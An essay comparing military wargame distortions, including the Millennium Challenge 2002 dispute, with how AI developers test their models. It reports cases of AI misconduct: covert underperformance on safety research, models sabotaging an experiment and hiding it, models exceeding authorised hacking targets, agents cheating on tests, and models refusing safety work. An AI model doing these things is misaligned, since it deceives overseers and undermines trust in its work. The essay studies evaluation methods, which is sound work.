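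Some umpires have changed results to please their superiors. The U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002) describes a wargame that Japan held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. Several Japanese carriers sank in the game. This offended the officers who had planned the battle, so the umpires cancelled the sinkings. Japan then lost four carriers in the real battle.

Unrecorded rulings by umpires do further damage, because an analyst may mistake them for consequences of what the players did. Controllers who play Red are supposed to give Blue the opposition that the game requires, but Weuve and colleagues also warn that these controllers can "go native", or start playing to win in ways that no longer serve the game's purpose.

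### Observers, senior players and sponsors

Weuve and colleagues say that players often change their behaviour when officials from their own service or agency are watching. They give this as one reason why many high-level American games exclude foreigners. A naval officer might hesitate to expose a weakness in aircraft carriers in front of an admiral who is asking Congress for more of them. The claim is plausible, but it rests on game designers' experience, and they do not estimate the size of the effect.

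*The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes three groups who often interfere with a game's design: the game director's superiors, the senior players who lead each team, and the sponsor. Few of them are experts in game design, and they may have a stake in the answer. Downes-Martin compares their position with that of scientists who commit fraud. Research found that in nearly all fraud cases, the scientists thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected to reproduce an experiment exactly. All three conditions can apply to an important wargame.

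Downes-Martin saw some of this interference himself. In one major game, a senior leader from the director's organisation and the sponsor's representative insisted on changing the design halfway through. The sponsor lost information it needed, and nobody could compare the data from before and after the change. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the game during play, which damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had commissioned it.

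A sponsor's organisation can also distort a game without wanting any particular answer. One sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin what the game's main objective was and saw no need for him to meet their boss. He insisted on meeting the sponsor, who flatly contradicted the staff's account, so a game designed around it would have had the wrong objective.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most famous dispute about a control cell concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, which the US Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August that year. Congress had required the event, which cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members at 17 simulation sites and nine sites with live forces. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it was meant to assess whether a joint headquarters could carry out "rapid decisive operations", a new concept of war that relied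 heavily on superior information.

Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officials involved, gives the fullest account of the wargame in *Millennium Challenge*. The scenario was set in 2007. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a Blue team of 350 against a Red team of 90, which most people understood to represent Iraq or Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had chosen him for his deviousness and announced beforehand that Red would have free play and could win.

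Van Riper already distrusted the command. In its previous big game, in 2001, the control cell had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The cell had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then reported to Congress that the game had supported its concepts, and promised Van Riper an honest game the next year.

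In the 2002 game, Blue sent Red an ultimatum with eight demands, the last of which was surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, so he struck first. Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed Blue's ships. In what Van Riper said was "five, maybe ten minutes", the attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

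Kernan told control to refloat the ships because real troops in North Carolina and California were waiting to practise a landing that depended on the simulated fleet. According to Van Riper's account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), control ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and based this ruling on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

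Control had already restricted Red before the attack on the fleet. It did not let Red's terrorist allies lay mines or fire missiles at American ships before play began, and on the first two days it limited Red's efforts to obscure its commander's link to the country's leader. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders to Red's chief of staff. A new rule for night-time play allowed Blue, but not Red, to start fights. The table lists some of control's other decisions, with a judgement in the last column about whether the live exercise required them.

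| What control did | Reason given | Did the live exercise require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Made Red expose its air defences and hold fire during the landings | Live forces had to land on schedule | Probably |
| Refused to let Red use chemical weapons | Out of character for Red; secrecy rules; later, the short time for which aircraft were available | Possibly, but the reason changed |
| Refused Red's request to shoot down an aircraft carrying Blue's forces to the region | A computer could not interrupt its simulation of the deployment | No |
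| Scripted a surrender on two of four disputed islands | Blue lacked the strength to attack all four | Apparently not |
| Supplied the Red commander's location daily until his planned death | Blue could not find him | Apparently not |

The last row shows how the command lost evidence by scripting events. Blue's failure to find the enemy commander mattered because the concept relied on superior information. Once control gave Blue his location, the successful raid against him did not show that Blue could have found him on its own.

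Van Riper complained to Kernan, who replied that a real enemy would never have acted as Red did. Six days into the exercise, Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander but stayed on as an adviser. His complaints soon reached the press. The Pentagon declassified part of his written report in 2024, eleven years after a request described in the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

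### What each side gets right

The Pentagon responded that critics had confused a wargame with an experiment and a live exercise. In a briefing transcribed in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that exercises routinely revive destroyed forces because otherwise a soldier who "dies" on the first day would sit in the desert for the next 13 days learning nothing.

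This is a good defence of refloating the fleet, provided analysts keep the original result. Kernan's explanation of the schedule, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), is also partly convincing. The large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so he could not wait for simulated chemical weapons to disperse. The U.S. Naval Institute doubted that many of the 13,500 participants were live troops, but even a small live force has to keep to a schedule.

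Kernan also gave good reasons to distrust Red's opening victory. Live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match, so Blue's ships sat within sight of shore instead of far out at sea. The model's ship defences had also started firing at simulated civilian traffic, so control had switched off some of the defences. Red's attack may have succeeded partly because of faults in the simulation.

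A retired naval officer had checked the losses for a different fault, which prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. Removing every hit by air-launched missiles saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. This makes the result seem more reliable, but he did not correct for the fleet's position close to shore or for the defences that control had switched off. Nobody seems to have replayed the attack with all the faults corrected, so the 19 sinkings show a possible danger but are a poor estimate of how many ships a real attack would sink.

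Some of the errors favoured Blue. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more interceptor missiles than it could have had in 2007, even if the first 50 of a new model had arrived a year early. He warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success in missile defence.

Van Riper already thought the new concepts were dangerous, so he was not a neutral critic. Zenko writes that Red set out to win to expose the concepts' weaknesses. But Red needed a commander who would look for those weaknesses, and if control wanted a less inventive enemy, it should not have promised free play. Kernan later said he wished he had never used the phrase.

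The critics' strongest objection is to what the command concluded. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) reports that the people who developed the concepts also oversaw the Red, Blue and control cells and ran the analysis. Anderson had been on the Red team, so he too was a party to the dispute. By this account, control restored Blue's forces several times and removed more of Red's capabilities each time, until Blue could hold its own. The deputy commander then claimed that the event had validated the concepts.

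Joint Forces Command eventually conceded much of the criticism. In its final report, quoted by Zenko, it said that control had restricted Red until "the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory. The result therefore could not show that the concept works against an enemy who is free to respond.

The event could still produce useful evidence about things the script barely affected. Kernan was pleased with a new communications system that let Blue's commander plan with more than 400 people while flying across the country, losing contact for only about 15 minutes. The flight and the system were real, so this result did not depend on who had won the simulated battle. Kernan was also more cautious about the concepts than his deputy, and said that one of the most important, effects-based operations, wasn't ready.

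### How a task's stated purpose changes a model's effort

A developer that evaluates its own AI model is the sponsor, the designer and the control cell at once. It writes the prompt, builds the simulated world, chooses the judge and decides what to publish. Its influence starts with how it describes the task to the model.

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presented as research to make AI either safer or more capable. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items under the safety label and about 16 per cent under the capabilities label.

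The tasks were matched, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so not all models react this way. The drop was associated with GPT-6 Astra's ethical doubts about the work, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Some tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, gave reasonable grounds for doubt, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse many of these openly.

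More accurate scoring would not fix this. A perfect grader would still record 10 per cent under the safety label, and the developer might conclude that the model could do no better. OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed the behaviour. A wargame sponsor would have the same problem if an officer who disliked a new concept quietly made a poor attempt at using it.

Changes to the instructions can have much larger effects. In the hacking exercises run by Souly and colleagues, adding one sentence about what was off limits made GPT-6 Astra take forbidden actions far less often. That sentence clarified the rules, so it was meant to change the model's behaviour. OpenAI's finding is more worrying for evaluators because the label should not have affected how well the model wrote code.

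### Simulated users and auditor models

An AI model that plays a user during a test has much the same job as a controller who plays Red. In some tests it acts as an *auditor*, which looks for one type of misconduct and tries a new approach whenever the tested model behaves well. This is a sensible way to find out whether misconduct is possible, but a poor way to estimate how often it will happen, because few users spend a whole conversation trying to provoke it.

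As an invented example, suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of misbehaving after each message from an auditor, and each message is an independent attempt. The chance of at least one failure in *k* messages is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ᵏ

If each message independently had a 2 per cent chance of making the model fail, the chance of at least one failure would be 2 per cent after one message, 18 per cent after ten and 45 per cent after thirty. A developer could therefore report very different failure rates for the same model by changing only the length of the conversation. Real messages are not independent, since a skilled auditor learns from each refusal and the model may become more suspicious.

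In coding tests by Zhong and colleagues, agents cheated slightly more often when they could resubmit failed work. But the pressure came from automatic test results, so a simulated user who argued, flattered or threatened could have a larger effect.

An auditor can also make a model behave better by revealing that it is being tested. Models sometimes treat being asked whether they are in a test as a sign that they are, so asking halfway through may change how the model behaves for the rest of the test.

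Even a cooperative simulated user can bias a test. In Anthropic's refund example, the simulated customer might volunteer an order number and proof of identity in the first message, while real customers might forget both and lose their temper. The agent would then look more competent in the test than it would with real customers, even if the judge scored every conversation correctly.

### Judge models

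A judge model's errors can be large, but they are easier to correct than an umpire's because developers can keep the transcripts of finished runs and score them again.

In the study by Heidari and colleagues, for example, the same judge found signs of test awareness in a few per cent of the Olmo models' answers under one set of scoring instructions and in more than half under another.

Open-ended answers are hard to score even with two reviewers. When two reviewers compared models' free-form recommendations with their usual menu choices for Jensen and colleagues, both saw a match in 20 of the 40 cases and neither did in 12, so they agreed 80 per cent of the time. But they would often have agreed by luck. If each said "match" in 60 per cent of cases, chance alone would produce agreement 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

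(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

The reviewers therefore reached just under 60 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. A developer who relied on only one of them could have reported a noticeably different result.

Judges cause the most trouble when the misconduct is rare. Let *p* be the true rate of misconduct, *s* the share of real cases that the judge catches, and *f* the share of innocent runs that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

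s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs, and the judge catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 2 per cent of the other runs. In 1,000 runs, the judge correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags about 20. The reported rate is 2.9 per cent, almost three times the true rate, and most of the flags are wrong. If a new version of the agent never misbehaved, the judge would still report a rate of 2 per cent.

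Even with a perfect judge, developers must decide what to count. For the same runs, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on whether cheating counted as failure or success. An evaluator who wanted a particular conclusion could reach it just by choosing the scoring rule after seeing the results.

### Developers as sponsors of their own tests

Developers have a commercial interest in how their models score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, which introduced that model, described a new test based on the break-in at Hugging Face. The test checks whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when run without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

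The same model behaved much worse in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, attacking an outsider in 32 per cent of runs.

The two tests used different scenarios and probably different instructions. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, one sentence cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of forbidden actions from 52 to 8 per cent. Differences in wording could therefore account for much of the gap between 0 and 32 per cent, even if both organisations scored every run honestly. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that OpenAI rigged its test.

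A developer can therefore get a good result without falsifying anything, by choosing which test to publish. A test based on a recent scandal is particularly likely to show improvement, because it checks for the failure the developer had most reason to fix. The result may reflect real progress on that failure but reveal little about others.

Developers sometimes publish results that embarrass them. OpenAI disclosed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, and Anthropic withdrew its own more favourable explanation of its hacking incidents. But outsiders still see only what a company decides to release, much as the public had to wait until 2010 for the final report on Millennium Challenge.

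An outside evaluator has less reason to choose a flattering test or a lenient judge, but may be no better at getting the model to behave normally. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and, according to Transformer, concluded that the model's awareness of being tested had made Apollo's tests much less useful.

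## Remedies from wargaming and how they would change an AI evaluation

Wargame designers have remedies for many of these distortions, though most are based on experience rather than measurement. Some, such as repeating a game under controlled conditions, are hard to do with busy officials but easy with AI agents. Others, such as asking players afterwards why they acted as they did, are much less useful when the player is a language model.

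### Checking a design piece by piece

Weuve and colleagues first listed games that had gone wrong, but decided that a list of remembered failures had no theory behind it and might miss something. They then divided a wargame into ten elements and asked how each could fail. The elements are objectives, scenario, database, models, rules and procedures, infrastructure, participants, analysis, culture and environment, and audience. They call the method Game Element Analysis.

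It is useful mainly because it raises questions a designer might not think of. For example, a designer may worry about giving players too little information but overlook the harm of overly specific information, which draws players towards one action that may be wrong in the real world. A crude model of air combat may be good enough for a game about supplies but useless for one about air combat. A local computer network may be faster or more reliable than the global one it represents.

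These questions apply to AI tests almost unchanged. If a third of the messages in a simulated mailbox concern a crime, the agent can tell what the test is about. A judge model that works well on short answers may fail on long records of agents at work. Tools that never break are also a flaw in a test, because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, according to the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

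AI evaluators sometimes neglect even a test's objectives. *I must delete the evidence* criticises two tests by Schoen and colleagues that check whether a model will report illegal activity to the authorities without telling its user. Schoen and colleagues never specified which response was appropriate, so it is unclear whether a high rate of reporting is desirable.

Weuve and colleagues do not compare games designed with and without their method, and they say their approach is not strictly scientific. A checklist also can't correct a designer's judgement. A designer who wrongly thinks a mailbox looks realistic will answer the question about realism wrongly, so it helps if someone else does the checking.

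### Random assignment and repeated play

The International Crisis Wargame is the 580-player game that Jacquelyn Schneider described in her interview. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on two years of games with 115 teams, in places including Stanford, Norway and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country in a dispute with a nuclear-armed neighbour.

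The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. A team could have a cyber weapon that disabled the neighbour's nuclear command system, a vulnerability to the same kind of weapon in its own system, both, or neither. Every team then wrote one plan for a mild crisis and another for a severe one, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

No team used nuclear weapons in the mild crisis. In the severe one, 21 per cent of the teams with only the cyber weapon did, as did 11 per cent of those with both the weapon and the weakness. None of the other teams did. Overall, nine or ten teams (about 9 per cent) used nuclear weapons. If the cyber weapon had no effect and half the teams had it, the chance that nine teams using nuclear weapons would all come from that half is about one in 500 (0.5⁹). The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence, because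 it amounts to only about three teams.

The designers gave up the opponent and the control cell to get this comparison. Nobody responded to a team's first plan, and the severe crisis began the same way whatever the team had done. The game therefore could not produce the spirals seen in RAND's crisis games, where each side reacted to the other.

Random assignment also does not ensure that players believe what they read. In the severe crisis, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without the cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Evaluators should therefore check what an agent thought its situation was. Schneider and colleagues asked players factual questions about the scenario. In an online version of the game, 97.5 per cent answered correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who received the same material as a survey.

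An AI evaluator can vary a scenario in the same way without taking two years. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research would change the tested model, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. For comparison, they included research with ordinary aims, such as making a model better at mathematics.

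The researchers confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do safety research. The models sometimes refused the comparison tasks too, which exposed a fault in the test. The researchers had told a second model, which played the user and ran the simulation, to look for misconduct, and it sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to make them objectionable. For instance, it changed a mathematics task into one about training models to do pupils' homework instead of teaching them. The researchers removed the instruction from some versions of the test. Without the comparison tasks, they might have blamed the tested models for all the refusals.

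Repetition is cheap, but it has a limit that evaluators can calculate. Runs of one scenario tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of runs spread over many scenarios. The effective number of independent runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs of each scenario, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (no more than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, a thousand runs of one scenario are worth about two independent runs as evidence of how the agent behaves across scenarios. A thousand runs spread over 500 scenarios are worth about 667.

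The same limit applies to runs of a single model, which repeat that model's biases, as League and Dawson warned.

### Fixed rules and hidden endings

A control cell makes a game hard to repeat, since umpires may rule differently each time. In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) explain that they gave their online nuclear game fixed rules so that they could avoid umpires' biases and run it many times. They also left out any built-in penalty for using nuclear weapons, because it would have influenced the behaviour they wanted to study.

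But a mistake in a fixed rule is also repeated in every game that uses it. Curry (2020), in *Professional Wargaming*, recreated and played many old military games and found major errors in them. The British Army's rules of 1896 advised umpires that a frontal cavalry attack on artillery "should not be considered impracticable", four decades after the disastrous Charge of the Light Brigade. In its rules and scenarios of 1936, the US Naval War College expected daytime battles between big-gun ships, gave aircraft a minor role and included no convoys. A thousand games under those rules would have produced precise but misleading results about the coming war in the Pacific.

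Curry still considers such games valuable. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, later said that the college's games had prepared the navy for everything in the war except kamikaze attacks. Officers can learn to think about a war from a game that predicts its battles badly, but an AI evaluation that aims to predict an agent's conduct has to predict it well to serve its purpose.

In an AI test, fixed rules also require a simulated world that responds the same way to the same action. Such a world is easy to build for simple tasks, but it fails when an agent does something reasonable that it has no response for.

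Hidden endings are also easier with software. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that SIGNAL's known final round probably influenced play, and say they fixed the number of rounds because the board version had to fit into scheduled events. If a game instead continues after each round with probability *c*, it lasts 1/(1 − *c*) rounds on average, or five if *c* is 0.8. But a fifth of games would end after one round, and about 11 per cent would go beyond ten (0.8¹⁰). Software can handle this variation much more easily than a scheduled event can.

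The end of a single phase can also affect play. In the board version, the designers set no time limit for planning, because a limit would have let a player wait until the last moment and then lay out a huge attack that nobody had time to answer.

An AI evaluator can leave out of the prompt when the run will end, and let each run continue for a random time. GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games with deadlines suggests that this could matter a lot, although those games also had different scenarios from the games without deadlines. An agent may still guess that a run is over when it has finished the task. If the real job has a deadline, hiding it makes the test less realistic, so the evaluator should run versions with and without a stated deadline.

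### The dispute over experimental control

In *Next-generation wargames* (2018), Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues proposed combining wargames with experimental methods. Many wargamers had long doubted that this was possible. Weuve and colleagues wrote in 2004 that treating games as sources of experimental evidence is not generally useful. They think good analysis of a game resembles history, explaining why players made their decisions and how those decisions led to later events. A 2026 War on the Rocks article made a related objection to wargames between AI models, arguing that such games treat wargaming as a search for the best response within a fixed set of actions.

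*Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) attributes some of the resistance to the "guild-like communities" around wargames. But the critics are right that control has drawbacks. In SIGNAL, building infrastructure takes as long as firing a missile, and players choose from a set of cards, so they can't take a type of action the designers left out.

Letchford and colleagues accept this and reply that experimental games complement exploratory ones instead of replacing them. They admit that SIGNAL lacks the realism of a tactical game and the contact with policymakers that a seminar game offers.

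The reply is convincing but limited, and a controlled game can still produce surprises. Teams in the International Crisis Wargame wrote plans in their own words, and one player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for wanting to use nuclear weapons, which no menu of options would have included.

AI evaluators can use both approaches in turn, first letting agents act freely in varied situations and reviewing what they do, then building a controlled test around any misconduct they find. The controlled test should use new scenarios, because an agent may have misbehaved in the original one for some accidental reason.

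### Records and debriefs

The online version of SIGNAL recorded every move automatically, including cards that a player laid out and then withdrew, perhaps because an opponent's threat had worked. The board version relied on data sheets that players filled in, and could miss important conversations. AI agents leave a detailed record by default, like the online game's, since software can save every message and tool call.

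Such a record shows what an agent did but not necessarily why. Wargamers use debriefs to learn the reasons, though Weuve and colleagues warn that a loose collection of opinions and feelings is not enough, even when the players are people. Schneider and colleagues surveyed each player separately and found disagreements that did not appear in the team's single plan.

Debriefing a model is less reliable, because its account of its reasons may be wrong, but it can still reveal facts. Anthropic describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined an AI experiment by replacing essential data with zeros and let the run appear successful. The model disclosed the change only after investigators directly asked it to vouch for the work. They could check that admission against the files, but a denial alone would have been little evidence that the work was sound.

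Evaluators should therefore ask the agent mainly about actions they can check, and only after the run, since such questions can make a model suspect a test. To find out why an agent acted, they can return it to an earlier point, remove the suspected cause and run it again, which is impossible with people. If an agent says it refused a task because of one email, but refuses just as often when that email is gone, its explanation is probably wrong.

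### Tests built from real use

Immersion is the hardest remedy to transfer. With an AI agent, it becomes a technical problem of making tests look like ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues start with real conversations between users and an older model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have a new model write the next reply. A grader model then counts several types of misbehaviour. The researchers treat these counts as predictions and compare them with the new model's behaviour after release.

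The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was correct 54 per cent of the time on the same types of misbehaviour.

The simulated conversations also looked much more like real use than traditional tests did. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of runs from every traditional type of test as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Many of the signs that gave the traditional tests away were simple, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called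 "solution.py".

The method's worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software. OpenAI may be able to fix these differences.

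A more basic problem is that a sample of conversations can easily miss rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing it. We can also learn little from old conversations about what a model will do with powers that no earlier model had. The method therefore cannot replace tests that deliberately create dangerous situations.

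Agents with tools are harder to simulate, because an agent may open a file or send a request in the replay that it didn't in the original run. Williams and colleagues had another model invent the tools' responses, and asked a third model to tell real and simulated endings apart. With little help, the simulation passed as the real one in 11.6 per cent of pairs. This rose to 49.5 per cent when the simulating model could consult the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A rate of 50 per cent would mean the judge was guessing. But the simulator and the judge were both versions of GPT-5.4, so a different model might notice flaws that this judge missed.

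Souly and colleagues built a simulation that copied the tools and prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used tasks taken from their own staff's work with it. The best model they tested could tell simulated from real work only 62 per cent of the time. But when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the simulation still seemed more like a test to the models than real work did, because better tools cannot hide a clue in the task itself.

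Evaluators can also filter out unrealistic runs. In the software that Souly and colleagues used, the model running the test can rewind a conversation when the agent says it suspects a test, and try another approach. But this filter misses conversations in which the agent suspects a test without saying so. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 50 of 100 conversations and says so in 40. If the evaluator drops those 40, the agent still suspects a test in 10 of the remaining 60, though it never says so. It is safer to have other models rate the scenarios beforehand and discard the unconvincing ones, because the tested agent's behaviour then cannot affect which runs count.

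A simpler but partial check is to compare how often a model mentions being tested during the evaluation with how often it does so in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates in real use and in most of the Beam model's safety tests. The exception was a test of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. In that test, the model sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which may be what its developer wants.

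### Separating those who run, score and commission the test

Tests built from real use depend on private data, so the developer usually has to run them, which wargamers would see as a conflict of interest. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend that a sponsor should never play Blue or judge the results, but should play Red, whose job is to defeat the sponsor's ideas. Blue must be able to lose. An independent board should review everything from the objectives to the analysis and have the power to act on what it finds.

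This advice is the judgement of 17 experienced wargamers, who did not test it. Some of it is hard to put into practice. For example, they suggest keeping a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that the sponsor accepts the result, without letting those preconceptions shape the design.

In an AI evaluation, the developer's staff could play Red by inventing situations in which the model might fail. Outsiders could add scenarios that the developer has never seen and score the records without knowing which model produced them. The main obstacle is outsiders' lack of access to private data. To see how well outsiders could do without it, Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The method predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for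 guessing. Its estimates of how often models misbehaved were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

A developer can also limit its own freedom by publishing predictions and scoring rules before it sees the results. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and one failed. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. The safeguard was incomplete because they updated their method after the model's release, though before examining the data they used to check it. Still, a result the developer would have preferred not to find is some evidence that the test was fair.

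### Redesigning a fraud test

An invented example shows how the remedies fit together. In a set-up like the blackmail experiment in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, an agent that runs a company's email must send the quarterly sales figures to a bank. The mailbox contains 15 messages, four of which reveal that the finance director made up some of the sales. The developer runs the test 50 times, and a judge model scores each run for "integrity".

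Game Element Analysis turns up several likely distortions:

| Element | Likely distortion | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "Integrity" could mean refusing, telling a manager or calling the police | Define the outcomes before any runs |
| Scenario | The fraud fills a quarter of the mailbox | Hide it among thousands of ordinary messages |
| Rules | The agent has a special tool for contacting regulators, which invites its use | Provide only normal email tools |
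| Participants | A simulated director keeps arguing until the agent gives in | Use the same few replies in every run |
| Analysis | The developer has nothing to compare the score with | Add mailboxes without fraud |
| Audience | The developer writes, scores and publishes the test | Have outsiders write half the mailboxes and score all the runs |

The evaluator first has to decide what to count. *Why did my model do that?* describes a similar scenario, in which a model working on a funding email discovers that the main client uses the company's product for mass surveillance. The model sometimes adds a warning to the email, sometimes refuses, and sometimes does the work without comment. In the fraud test, the main outcome could be "silent sending", where the agent sends the figures and tells nobody at the company who could look into them. Code can check whether the figures went out, but someone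 has to read the messages to see whether the agent raised the problem. The evaluator should count reports to outsiders separately, because some sponsors would welcome them and others would consider them a serious breach.

Next, the evaluator builds 100 mailboxes from real ones, with the owners' permission and the names removed, and has other models reject any that look fake. Each mailbox has three versions: one with the fraud, one with the same alarming messages plus a message from the auditors showing that the sales were genuine, and one with nothing suspicious. The second version is important because agents can raise false alarms. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* quotes Anthropic's warning that whistleblowing by its models could misfire if they see "incomplete or misleading information".

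Running every version twice gives 600 runs, each starting with no memory of the others. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 runs of each version give about as much information as 133 independent runs. The margin of error is then at most 8.5 percentage points for each rate and about 12 points for the difference between two versions. To test the effect of pressure, the evaluator could repeat everything with an urgent deadline from the bank, for a total of 1,200 runs.

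Each run continues for a random time after the agent sends or refuses to send the figures, because an agent that seems to stay silent may report the problem a few messages later. The scorers don't know which model's output they are reading. People should check every run that a judge model flags, and a sample of the others. Souly and colleagues reviewed some of the runs that their judge had flagged for sabotage, and all the runs they reviewed were false alarms.

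Suppose three agents produce these invented rates of silent sending:

| Version of the mailbox | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing suspicious | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Alarming messages with an innocent explanation | 96% | 88% | 11% |
| Fraud | 92% | 14% | 6% |

The original test contained only fraud, so Agent C would have come out best. But Agent C raises the alarm almost as often when the sales are genuine. The evidence is the difference between how often an agent raises the alarm in the fraudulent version and in the innocent one. This difference is 74 points for Agent B, far outside the margin of error, and only 4 or 5 points for the other two. Agent B responds to the fraud itself, Agent C responds to alarming messages, and Agent A responds to hardly anything.

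Evaluation awareness could still affect the result. The alarming messages appear in both versions, so an agent that suspects a test whenever it sees them will probably do so in both. If suspicion only made it raise the alarm, it would look like Agent C. But suspicion might also make it read more carefully than it would at work and notice the auditors' explanation. Agent B's score would then overstate how well it would do at work.

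The developer can check part of this after release. Many messages in real mailboxes look suspicious but have an innocent explanation, so with users' permission the developer can compare the agent's false alarm rate in real use with the 12 per cent in the test. Proven fraud is much rarer, so collecting enough cases to check the 14 per cent may take years.
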